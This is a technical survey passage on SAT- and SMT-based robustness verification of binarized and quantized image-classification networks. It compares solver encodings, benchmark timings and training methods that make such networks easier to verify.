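If all three inputs are +1, the literals are true, false and true. That makes h true, m false and p true, so y is correctly true. With three inputs, this is almost the same circuit as the sequential counter, since h is r(2, 1) and m is r(2, 2). The circuits differ more in larger neurons, where the network sorts small groups, merges them, and keeps only the first b positions. Jia and Rinard give its size as O(n log² b). Ignoring constant factors, 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 give about 3,200, compared with 5,000 for the sequential counter. With a threshold of 5, the network is slightly larger than the counter (about 540 compared with 500). *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*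 uses cardinality networks to count counterexamples.

Pseudo-Boolean constraints are linear inequalities over Boolean variables with integer coefficients, and two of them describe the neuron with no extra variables:

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + 2·¬y ≥ 2

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y

If y is true, the top line requires two true literals and the bottom line allows all three. If y is false, the term 2·¬y satisfies the top line by itself and the bottom line allows only one true literal. For a general neuron with literals l₁ to lₙ, the coefficients are b and n − b + 1:

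l₁ + … + lₙ + b·¬y ≥ b

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ (b − 1) + (n − b + 1)·y

These coefficients do the work of the constant M in the big-M method, each switching its inequality off when it should not apply.

| Method | Extra variables for the example | Constraints for the example | Growth per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause per combination | 0 | 6 clauses | "n + 1 choose b" |
| Sequential counter | 2 | 10 clauses | O(nb) |
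| Cardinality network | 3 | 12 clauses | O(n log² b) |
| Pseudo-Boolean | 0 | 2 inequalities | 2 inequalities |
| Native counting | 0 | 1 constraint | 1 constraint |

### How MiniSatCS counts

The last row of the table describes MiniSatCS, which Jia and Rinard built in 2020 by extending MiniSat 2.2, a compact and widely used SAT solver. MiniSatCS relies on the fact that conflict-driven search can handle constraints that are not clauses, as long as the solver can work out which values each constraint forces and why.

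MiniSatCS keeps two counters for each neuron, one for the literals already known to be true and one for those known to be false. Whenever a variable receives a value, the solver updates the counters of the constraints that contain it, so it never has to rescan a list of inputs. For a neuron y ⇔ (at least b of n literals are true), the counters can trigger four inferences:

- once b literals are true, y must be true;
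- once n − b + 1 literals are false, y must be false;
- if y is true and n − b literals are false, all the others must be true;
- if y is false and b − 1 literals are true, all the others must be false.

(MiniSatCS stores "at most" constraints internally, which amounts to negating the literals.)

Suppose the solver sets x₁ to false in the example neuron. One literal is now false, which forces nothing. The solver then sets x₂ to true, which makes ¬x₂ false and brings the count of false literals to n − b + 1 = 2. The output y must now be false, whatever the value of x₃. The solver can also infer inputs from the output. If y is false and x₃ is true, one literal is already true, so x₁ must be false and x₂ must be true.

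If such an inference later contributes to a conflict, the solver uses a reason clause to identify its cause. In the forward example, this clause is (x₁ or ¬x₂ or ¬y), which leaves only ¬y when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. It is one of the six clauses in the neuron's direct translation. For larger neurons too, every reason clause in its shortest form belongs to the direct translation. That translation is far too long to write out for a large neuron, but a counting solver generates only the clauses its search needs.

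This scheme also handles inputs with more than two values. If a pixel can take the values 3, 4 and 5, the encoding replaces it with 3 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are Boolean, and adds the clause (t₁ or ¬t₂). Without the clause, 4 would have two representations, and the solver might search both. The first layer then counts t₁ and t₂ like any other literals.

### MiniSatCS against other solvers

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with unmodified MiniSat, Z3 and RoundingSat. For MiniSat, they encoded the constraints as sequential counters and, in a few tests, as cardinality networks. Z3, a general SMT solver, accepts pseudo-Boolean constraints but compiles them into sorting circuits when it needs them. RoundingSat works on the two inequalities directly and uses linear programming to speed up the search. The networks had two or four convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights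 across an image, followed by ordinary layers. They classified MNIST digits or the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. Each solver had up to an hour per image on 40 test images.

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat, counters | MiniSat, cardinality networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.002 s | 0.048 s | 0.089 s | 2.249 s | – |
| MNIST, large | 0.664 s | 33.9 s | 146.6 s | 225.9 s | – |
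| MNIST, small, trained for robustness | 0.001 s | 0.021 s | 0.040 s | 0.060 s | 0.034 s |
| MNIST, large, trained for robustness | 0.005 s | 0.088 s | 0.530 s | 0.242 s | 0.388 s |
| CIFAR10, small | 0.003 s | 0.081 s | 0.590 s | 3.981 s | – |
| CIFAR10, large | 1.415 s | 19.2 s | 3,515 s | 168.1 s | – |

The entries are mean solving times. On the large CIFAR10 network, Z3 ran out of time on 92 per cent of the images. Across all of Jia and Rinard's tests, including several not in this table, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster than the alternatives. Cardinality networks helped MiniSat in one test and slowed it down in the other. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the low thresholds in their neural networks, for which the more compact encoding saves little.

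RoundingSat was faster than MiniSat with counters on all ten networks on which both were tested. It also encodes neurons without extra variables, so much of the speedup may come from avoiding the translation into clauses rather than from the specialised counters.

The table also overstates how well every solver performs in general, because Jia and Rinard had trained these networks to have few non-zero weights and, in the large ones, low thresholds. On a large CIFAR10 network trained without the step that lowers thresholds, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 took more than an hour on every image. MiniSatCS averaged 206 seconds and RoundingSat 301, and both failed on a few images. On the corresponding MNIST network, MiniSatCS timed out on 65 per cent of images.

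A NeurIPS reviewer judged Jia and Rinard's submission not ready for publication because it lacked meaningful baselines. The reviewer pointed out that pseudo-Boolean and constraint-programming solvers, some of them extensions of MiniSat, could already handle cardinality constraints without auxiliary variables. The submission also omitted cardinality networks. Jia and Rinard argued in reply that existing SAT extensions handle "at least b of these literals" but not the reified form, in which another variable represents whether that statement is true. They had already tested Z3, which supports the reified form. They also ran the cardinality-network encoding on three MNIST networks and found MiniSatCS 55 to 150 times faster.

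The reviewer welcomed the new experiments but still asked for the paper to drop its claim to be the first to handle reified constraints natively, since integer programming, constraint programming and pseudo-Boolean solvers can all express such constraints compactly. The two-inequality form supports this objection, because it needs only one extra term per inequality to include y. The published paper omits the claim and compares against RoundingSat, which was slower in every test.

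### Shorter reasons and checkable proofs

CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the solver that Yang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the same four inferences but explains them with shorter clauses. Suppose other constraints have set y to false and all three literals of the example neuron to true. This is a conflict because two true literals already require y to be true. MiniSatCS puts every true literal into the clause that explains the conflict, which gives (¬x₁ or x₂ or ¬x₃ or y). CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only as many as the threshold requires, for example (¬x₁ or x₂ or y). The shorter clause also rules out the same conflict when x₃ is false. For a neuron with 80 true literals and a threshold of 50, the clause shrinks from 81 literals to 51.

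The new solver also builds on CryptoMiniSat, which has more modern search techniques than MiniSat and supports XOR constraints ("an odd number of these literals is true"), which the team needed for counting counterexamples. Both solvers answered all 960 robustness questions. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was twice as fast on average and took at most 75 seconds per question, compared with up to 309 for MiniSatCS. The comparison does not separate the effect of shorter reasons from that of the newer base solver.

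A larger change is that other software can check the results. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked this way, and a bug in the solver could produce a false guarantee. Modern SAT solvers therefore write out a proof, essentially the list of clauses they learned, and a separate program checks that each clause follows from what came before. The standard proof formats have no step for counting constraints, so MiniSatCS cannot produce such a proof.

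Yang and colleagues added a step that derives a clause from a neuron. Their illustration happens to use the same three-input neuron, together with four other conditions: (x₁ or ¬x₂), (¬x₁ or x₃), y is false, and an odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ is true. The proof that these cannot all hold goes as follows:

1. The solver tries x₃ = true. Since y is false, the neuron allows only one true literal, so x₁ must be false and x₂ true. The proof records the two reasons, (¬x₁ or ¬x₃) and (x₂ or ¬x₃), as clauses derived from the neuron.
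2. These values violate (x₁ or ¬x₂), so the solver learns that x₃ is false.
3. From (¬x₁ or x₃) it follows that x₁ is false, and from (x₁ or ¬x₂) that x₂ is false.
4. Now ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true and x₁ is false. Two is an even number, which contradicts the last condition and completes the proof.

The checker confirms each step by doing its own counting. A formal proof covers the checker down to its machine code, so a user need not trust the solver. However, the certificate starts from the formula, so the checker would not catch a mistake in turning the trained network into that formula.

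To measure the overhead of certification, Yang and colleagues used the 125 unsatisfiable questions from the set of 960. Each question is whether flipping up to a given number of input bits can change the network's answer. The questions come from the work on quantitative verification, whose networks have one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. The time limit was 500 seconds. The competing solvers were CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, with the CNF encoding and a formally verified checker, and RoundingSat, with the pseudo-Boolean encoding and the checker VeriPB.

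| | CaDiCaL (CNF) | RoundingSat (pseudo-Boolean) | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, with a proof written | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| Solved and proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |

The two older approaches fail at different stages. CaDiCaL could not solve 48 of the questions, but the checker confirmed all of its proofs. RoundingSat solved nearly all the questions, but VeriPB could not finish checking 56 of its proofs in time. The low total for the pseudo-Boolean route is therefore due far more to slow proof checking than to slow solving.

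The abstract reports a ninefold speedup over earlier certified approaches based on CNF and pseudo-Boolean constraints. That figure is for combined solving and checking time compared with the CaDiCaL route; compared with RoundingSat and VeriPB, the speedup is 18-fold. For solving alone, the speedup is 26-fold over CaDiCaL and threefold over RoundingSat. All of these are averages over questions that both approaches completed, so they exclude those on which the earlier approach failed.

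Yang and colleagues also found a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN when they ran benchmarks through the proof checker. When a neuron's output was false, the solver negated the neuron's literals but did not update its record of which assignments to count, so it drew wrong conclusions. The bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

### Networks that are only partly binarized

All of these solvers require a network whose neurons count bits. Many practical designs binarize only some layers, because binarizing all of them reduces accuracy. If a ReLU layer sits between two binarized ones, it outputs real numbers, and the next neuron's sum no longer depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights. A SAT solver would have to simulate the floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, which usually takes far too much computation.

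Amir, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, instead extended Marabou, a verifier for networks over the real numbers, to support the sign function. Marabou builds on the Reluplex algorithm, which gives every neuron a real-valued variable and handles the weighted sums with the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear inequalities. Reluplex treats activation functions separately because they are not linear.

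For a sign neuron, let v be the weighted sum and f the output. The simplex method might propose v = 1 and f = −1, which satisfies the linear constraints but not f = sign(v). The solver corrects f to 1. If the next layer contains an equation such as w = 2f, this may now be wrong, so the simplex method repairs w, and the process continues. When repairs do not settle the matter, the solver splits the problem into two cases:

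- v ≥ 0 and f = 1;
- v ≤ −ε and f = −1, where ε is a small positive constant.

In each case the neuron is linear. The constant ε is there because the simplex method cannot express the strict inequality v < 0. Values between −ε and 0 fall into neither case, so the method is exact only if ε is small enough.

A network with hundreds of neurons has far too many combinations of cases to check one by one, so most of the engineering goes into avoiding splits. One technique replaces each sign function with a trapezoid that contains its graph. In an example from the paper, x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). The inputs to the two sign functions range from −2 to 4 and from −2 to 6. Either input could be negative, so considering each neuron separately gives a lower bound of −2 on the output. A linear program over both trapezoids raises the bound to −8/9. Since the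 output can only be −2, 0 or 2, this rules out −2 without any splitting.

When Marabou splits, it gives priority to neurons in early layers whose sums range about equally far above and below zero. A range from −10 to 10 produces two subproblems of similar difficulty, which suits parallel processing, while a range from −10 to 1 tends to produce one hard and one easy subproblem.

Amir and colleagues tested the method on two networks:

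| | MNIST network | XNOR-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | six blocks of 50 or 10 neurons | two binarized convolution blocks with max-pooling |
| Data | handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70.97% |
| Time limit (eight cores) | 5,000 s | 7,200 s |
| Robustness questions answered | 458 of 500 | 203 of 300 |

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several neighbouring values. Without the new splitting rule, Marabou answered only 218 of the MNIST questions. The benefit of the trapezoid technique was less clear, since the solver answered slightly more questions with it turned off.

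The MNIST total needs some care because half of the questions allow pixel brightness to change by 1 or more, up to 15. The paper gives brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so changes that large permit any image, and those questions do not test small perturbations. The XNOR-Net questions, with changes of 0.05 to 0.3, are a better test, and a third of them went unanswered. Amir and colleagues left a comparison with SAT-based verifiers for future work. The paper's contribution is to verify networks that the counting solvers cannot express.

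### General-purpose verifiers on traffic signs

Postovan and Erașcu (2023) provided a harder test for this kind of verifier in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, which published three networks that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes. The largest takes 64 × 64 colour images, has almost 1.8 million parameters and is 96.45 per cent accurate. It takes up 226 KiB, compared with 6,932 KiB for a 32-bit version. Max-pooling and batch normalization sit between the binarized convolutions, so the values passed between blocks are not limited to −1 and +1.

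The networks became a benchmark in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual event in which the organisers run all tools on the same questions. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) specifies perturbations of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for this benchmark. According to Postovan and Erașcu, no tool from the 2022 competition could handle it. In 2023, four of the seven tools produced answers, with a limit of eight minutes per question.

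The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 39 of the 45 questions. It uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds on every neuron and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The organisers penalised three of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Marabou gave 18 correct answers and one incorrect one. Postovan and Erașcu call this the highest number of correct answers, which appears to conflict with the 36 unpenalised answers of α,β-CROWN. Each of the four tools had between one and four faulty results, and the two researchers had not yet found the cause.

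Large size alone is not an obstacle to general-purpose tools, since these networks are far bigger than those in the certified experiments of Yang and colleagues. The weak point is reliability. The benchmark returned in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and the organisers have since tightened how they judge counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct.

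Under the 2026 rules, the input must respect the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. This allowance suits networks whose outputs vary smoothly, but the traffic-sign networks produce whole-number scores. If a tiny rounding error pushes a hidden sum across zero, a bit flips and a score can change by one or more, far beyond the tolerance. The counting solvers avoid this problem because they use no floating-point arithmetic, but neither MiniSatCS nor CryptoMiniSat-BNN is among the 13 tools in the 2026 ranking.

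## Training binarized networks that a solver can handle (2020–2025)

A solver's running time depends on the weights that training produces. Two BNNs with the same layers and almost the same accuracy can differ in verification time by a factor of more than 100,000. In 2020, two groups changed the training so that the resulting network would translate into a formula that was easier to solve.

### What makes a formula hard

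The size of a sequential counter grows with nb, where n is the number of non-zero weights and b is the threshold. An ordinary BNN has no zero weights, so n is the full number of inputs, and b is often near half of n. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 therefore needs 5,000 extra variables. If training sets 90 of the weights to zero and the threshold shrinks in proportion, n is 10 and b is 5, so the neuron needs only 50 extra variables, a hundredth as many. Lowering the threshold to 5 without removing any weights would reduce the number to 500.

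A low threshold also helps solvers that count inputs directly instead of encoding the count as clauses, because they can often determine a neuron's output sooner. Jia and Rinard argue statistically that if inputs agree or disagree at random, the output is hardest to predict when the threshold b is half the number of inputs n. A neuron with ten inputs outputs +1 for 62 per cent of random inputs if its threshold is 5, and for 99 per cent if its threshold is 2.

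Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, describe another difficulty. If a formula requires at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ to be true, then setting x₁ to true forces x₂ to be false and x₃ to be true. In a network, the constraint also defines an output y, as in y ⇔ (¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2). Setting x₁ to true then forces no other variable, because y can still take either value. Most constraints in a BNN formula have this form, so the solver has to guess many values before it reaches a conflict.

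### Zero weights and settled neurons

During training, a BNN keeps a real-valued copy w of each weight and normally uses only its sign. Narodytska and colleagues used ternary quantization instead, which also allows zero:

a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

They set the cut-off T to 0.03 or 0.04, based on the spread of weights in a normally trained network. If this removes the second and third inputs of the example neuron y ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2), only y ⇔ x₁ remains. The neuron then computes a different function, but the other weights can adapt because the inputs are removed during training. In some networks they also added an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and so pushes more of them below T.

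Their other change, stabilization, removes output variables. The permitted inputs determine a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's value before the sign function. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron's output is constant, and that constant can replace the whole constraint. For example, suppose a neuron computes 0.1(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.2, and x₁ and x₂ are −1 for every permitted input. Its value is then 0.4 or 0.6, so the output is always +1. To produce more such neurons, training also minimises −tanh(1 + l·u), which is low when l and u share a sign and lie far from zero. About 40 per cent of the neurons ended up with a constant output.

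Each test network had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and a total of 623,000 weights. Ternary quantization left 32,000 to 41,000 of these non-zero, and the L1 penalty reduced the number in the MNIST network to 20,000. The table gives test accuracy and the average number of clauses when each pixel may change by up to 5 grey levels.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST-back-image |
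|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5% | 82.1% | 74.3% |
| Ternary | 96.4%; 224,000 | 84.1%; 116,000 | 78.2%; 80,000 |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9%; 146,000 | 83.2%; 58,000 | 78.3%; 36,000 |
| Ternary, L1 | 96.0%; 20,000 | 83.7%; 115,000 | 78.4%; 53,000 |
| Ternary, L1, stabilized | 95.2%; 33,000 | 82.9%; 33,000 | 80.0%; 28,000 |

Most formulas for the ordinary networks hit a 10 GB memory limit during encoding, so those networks have no clause counts. For the ternary networks, the SAT solver Glucose solved at least 95 per cent of the questions within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Stabilization made Glucose three to six times faster. The L1 penalty helped a lot on MNIST and only slightly on the other two datasets. An ILP solver also benefited from these changes but solved fewer questions than Glucose.

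Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points on MNIST, and every ternary network was more accurate than the ordinary one on the two harder datasets. In the robustness tests at 5 grey levels, however, Glucose found a counterexample for 13 of 100 MNIST images in the network with the L1 penalty, and for 43 when that network had also been stabilized. The claimed 10- to 20-fold speedup over earlier work is relative to other researchers' smaller networks, because nobody could verify the ordinary version of this one.

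### BinMask

Ternary quantization works less well in convolutional networks. Jia and Rinard's smaller network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. For MNIST images, the third layer holds 94 per cent of the weights, so it largely determines how many weights in the whole network are zero. The second layer holds only 5 per cent of the weights, but it applies them at many positions in the image. Each position adds neurons to the formula, so this layer accounts for about two-thirds of all the inputs counted in the formula.

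BinMask gives each weight W a separate mask value M:

weight = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2

If M is negative, the second factor is zero and the connection disappears; otherwise the factor is 1 and the sign of W applies. Every M starts out positive, so training begins with a full network. A steady decay then pulls the positive mask values towards zero, and a connection survives only if training keeps pushing its M back up. BinMask needs no cut-off, whereas ternary quantization uses a single number to determine both the sign of a weight and whether it exists, and the designer has to tune the cut-off together with the L1 penalty.

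| MNIST, small network, no robust training | Ternary | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights overall | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights in layers 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16, 40, 84, 36% | 91, 90, 83, 92% |
| Inputs per neuron in layer 2 | about 154 | about 26 |
| Test accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |

The totals are nearly equal, but a neuron in the second layer has six times as many inputs under ternary quantization. If its threshold is also six times as high, its counter is 36 times as large.

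### A penalty on high thresholds

BinMask was not enough for the larger network, whose average threshold stayed above 100. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, which they call cardinality bound decay. For each neuron it is

η · max(b − 5, 0)

The penalty applies only to the part of a threshold above 5, and the constant η sets its strength. The table shows the effect on networks with robust training, for pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

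| η | MNIST: mean threshold | Mean time | Accuracy | CIFAR10: mean threshold | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 97.37% | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

The penalties speed up the solver with little loss of accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 even the weakest penalty lowers accuracy by 13 points, and stronger ones lower it further without making the solver noticeably faster.

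A few high thresholds can make solving slow even when the average threshold is low. In large MNIST networks without robust training, the penalty lowered the mean threshold to 4.3 with ternary weights and 3.8 with BinMask. But the highest threshold was 146 in the ternary network and 22 in the BinMask network. MiniSatCS took 886 seconds on average for the ternary network and 0.66 seconds for the BinMask network.

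### Training against a stronger attack

None of these techniques is designed to make the network robust. The usual way to do that is to attack the network during training and add the altered images to the training data. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within a permitted distance of the original. PGD uses slopes to find that direction, but the sign function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

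BNN training gets round this by pretending that the sign function has a different slope. A common choice is 1 when the neuron's value r lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Jia and Rinard noticed that networks trained this way withstood PGD but that the exact verifier still found counterexamples for many images, which suggests that the attack was weak. They replaced the hard cut-off with

1 − tanh²(αr)

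At r = 2, the cut-off sets the gradient to zero, while the new slope is 0.07 for α = 1 and 0.31 for α = 0.6. During training, a search over values from 0.6 to 3 picks the α that makes PGD succeed most often, hence the name adaptive gradient cancelling. In the last ten epochs (passes through the training data), MiniSatCS also supplies counterexamples for images on which PGD fails.

Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. For the large CIFAR10 network at 8/255, it was 11.13 per cent with the hard cut-off, 14.70 with α fixed at 1, 20.08 with the adaptive version, and 22.55 with the adaptive version plus the verifier's counterexamples. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 22.79 to 26.41 per cent, so the gap between it and verified accuracy shrank from almost 12 points to about 4. Ordinary accuracy was about 35 per cent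 in both the first and last configurations.

### What the speed costs

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture. The figures for the real-valued networks come from a 2019 paper by Kai Xiao and colleagues, who also trained their networks to be easy to verify and used an exact mixed-integer method. Times include building the formula. Each accuracy entry lists ordinary accuracy, then verified accuracy.

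| Data and change | Size | BNN time | Real-valued time | BNN accuracy | Real-valued accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 97.4 / 89.3% | 98.7 / 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 0.112 s | 157 s | 97.5 / 91.7% | 99.0 / 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 94.3 / 66.4% | 97.3 / 80.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 0.118 s | 204 s | 96.4 / 77.6% | 97.5 / 59.6% |
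| CIFAR10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 46.6 / 26.1% | 61.1 / 45.9% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | large | 0.175 s | 366 s | 47.4 / 30.5% | 61.4 / 41.4% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 37.8 / 18.9% | 40.5 / 20.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | large | 0.178 s | 422 s | 35.0 / 22.6% | 42.8 / 19.8% |

The BNNs were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify than the real-valued networks, and no BNN query reached the 120-second limit. Solving alone was 109 to 15,897 times faster, but in every comparison both methods spent most of their time building the formula. For real-valued networks, this step usually includes estimating bounds on the hidden neurons for each image. The ratios combine results from two sets of experiments, and Xiao and colleagues tested their large networks on only 1,000 images.

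The BNNs also benefit from input rounding, which the table doesn't show. Before the first layer, Jia and Rinard round every pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, slightly more than twice the largest change they consider. On MNIST the step is 0.61, which leaves at most three shades of grey, and a change of 0.3 can move a pixel between at most two of them. They report that the choice of step hardly affects accuracy on these datasets, though it might on images where fine shading matters.

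On CIFAR10 at 2/255, the BNNs lose 11 to 20 points of verified accuracy and about 14 points of ordinary accuracy, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the verified accuracy comparable in most cases. The BNNs do better in two rows, both for large networks, but there the real-valued verifier timed out on 24.1 and 5.4 per cent of the images, enough to account for the whole difference. On MNIST at 0.3, the small real-valued network also beats both BNNs.

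### Robust, small or merely inaccurate?

A network might be easy to verify because it is robust, because its neurons have few inputs and low thresholds, or because training has made it worse at its task. All three change together in the main results. The ablations, which used MiniSatCS on 40 images per network, separate them better.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Zero weights | Verified | Mean time |
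|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, robust training | Ternary, weak decay | 94.72% | 80% | 30% | 187 s |
| | Ternary, strong decay | 89.53% | 93% | 35% | 0.005 s |
| | BinMask | 94.31% | 94% | 52% | 0.001 s |
| CIFAR10 small, no robust training | Ternary | 54.78% | 82% | 0% | 0.267 s |
| | BinMask | 55.22% | 79% | 0% | 0.003 s |
| CIFAR10 large, no robust training | BinMask | 67.46% | 94% | 0% | 300 s |
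| | BinMask, threshold penalty | 63.18% | 88% | 0% | 1.4 s |

Lost accuracy is a poor explanation for the differences in verification time. The first and third MNIST networks are almost equally accurate, yet one takes 187,000 times as long to verify as the other. The second has lost five points of accuracy and is still slower to verify than the network with BinMask.

A network also doesn't have to be robust to be fast to verify. Neither of the small CIFAR10 networks has any verified images, yet BinMask still makes the solver about 90 times faster. In the large networks, the threshold penalty makes the solver 200 times faster, even though it leaves twice as many non-zero weights. However, nearly all of these CIFAR10 queries end in a counterexample, which can be much easier to find than a proof that none exists.

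A comparison of two settings of the threshold penalty η on MNIST includes proofs. Raising η from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changed accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.2, and left the share of zero weights at 89 per cent. It lowered the highest threshold from about 15 to 9 and the mean verification time from 32.8 to 0.009 seconds. One image that took 1,288 seconds accounts for nearly all of the 32.8-second mean. Without that image, the mean is 0.6 seconds, still more than 60 times the mean at the higher η.

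Robustness itself seems to make networks faster to verify. Jia and Rinard trained one large MNIST network against input changes of 0.1 and another against 0.3, then tested both at 0.3. The more robust one was 33 times faster to verify, even though it had more non-zero weights (13 per cent against 9). It was only about one percentage point less accurate. They suggest that a network less sensitive to its input lets the solver learn simpler clauses. They don't give the thresholds of these two networks, so lower thresholds could be part of the reason for the speedup. The stabilized networks of Narodytska and colleagues, by contrast, became faster to check but less robust on MNIST.

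So the number of inputs per neuron and the height of the thresholds matter most, and lost accuracy is mainly a side effect of reducing them. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so the large ratios are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### Intervals for networks with several bits

When activations have more than one bit, a neuron's output is no longer the yes-or-no result of testing a count. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) train these multi-bit networks for a simpler check, which computes the range of values each neuron can take.

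For the neuron 2a − b from the opening section, changes of up to 1 around a = 7, b = 3 give an output range of 2 to 4, which proves the answer "yes". Changes of up to 2 give a range of 1 to 4, and the check is inconclusive. The verifier then runs PGD inside the region. If that finds no counterexample, it splits the widest input range in two and repeats the check on both halves. There are finitely many quantized inputs, so the splitting must end and the method is complete. The method consists of ordinary network arithmetic, so it can run on graphics processors.

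Training uses the same ranges to penalise the network whenever a wrong label's highest possible score reaches the right label's lowest possible score. Rounding has no useful slope, so training uses a slope of 1 instead.

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks and allowed 20 seconds to verify each image. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy was 99.2 per cent, and verified accuracy was 98.8 per cent for changes of one unit and 95.6 per cent for changes of four. The corresponding figures on Fashion-MNIST were 86.3, 80.0 and 59.8 per cent. For changes of four units, SMT solvers had previously achieved at most 53 per cent on MNIST and 36 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, but on smaller networks not trained this way. If a unit is one of 256 grey levels, four units are about 0.016 on Jia and Rinard's scale, far below the 0.1 they used.

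The training accounts for most of the success. At four units, a single range check plus PGD left 19.23 per cent of Fashion-MNIST images undecided, and repeated splitting reduced this only to 18.51 per cent. The method is complete in theory, but it ran out of time on the remaining images.

The method performed poorly on CIFAR10. One setting gave 83.1 per cent accuracy but no verified images, and another gave 30.0 per cent accuracy with 22.4 per cent of images verified at four units. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the clamp that keeps values within the 8-bit format. The ranges are wider than the values that occur in normal operation, so their ends hit the limits of the format, where the slope is zero and training stalls.

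### Networks made of truth tables and gates

*Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) avoids large counts by giving each filter at most nine binary inputs and one binary output. After training, a program can try every input pattern, of which there are at most 512, and turn the resulting table into clauses. The arithmetic inside the filter can therefore use real-valued weights. For example, a filter that outputs 1 when 10x₀ − x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₃ is positive becomes "x₀, or x₂ and not x₃", which takes two clauses, (x₀ or x₂) and (x₀ or ¬x₃). x₁ drops out because it never affects the result.

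On MNIST, Benamira and colleagues report verified accuracies of 97.12 per cent for input changes of up to 0.1 and 86.24 per cent for changes of up to 0.3, higher than the figures in both columns of Jia and Rinard's table. For the larger changes, their formulas had one-fifth as many clauses as BNN formulas on MNIST and one-ninth as many on CIFAR10. A general SAT solver solved them without any timeouts.

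The design later grew to filters with up to 16 inputs. In *Truth Table Net*, presented in 2024, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues report 70.75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 and 41 per cent on the far larger ImageNet. They claim verification results only for MNIST and CIFAR10. Checking robustness took about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 seconds for α,β-CROWN on conventional networks. They now claim that their networks are faster to verify than BNNs throughout, but more robust only for small input changes.

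Each neuron in a logic gate network has only two inputs and computes a gate such as "and" or "exclusive or". The wiring is random and fixed, and training chooses among the 16 possible gates for each neuron. Every label has its own block of output gates, and the label with the most ones wins. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the small formulas these networks produce to check properties of all pairs of inputs, which is harder than checking the inputs close to a single one. For example, they checked whether a network that is confident about a person gives the same answer for anyone who differs only in ethnicity. Confidence is the winning label's share of all the ones. The formula contains two copies of the network, and a repeated search finds the lowest confidence level above which no counterexample exists.

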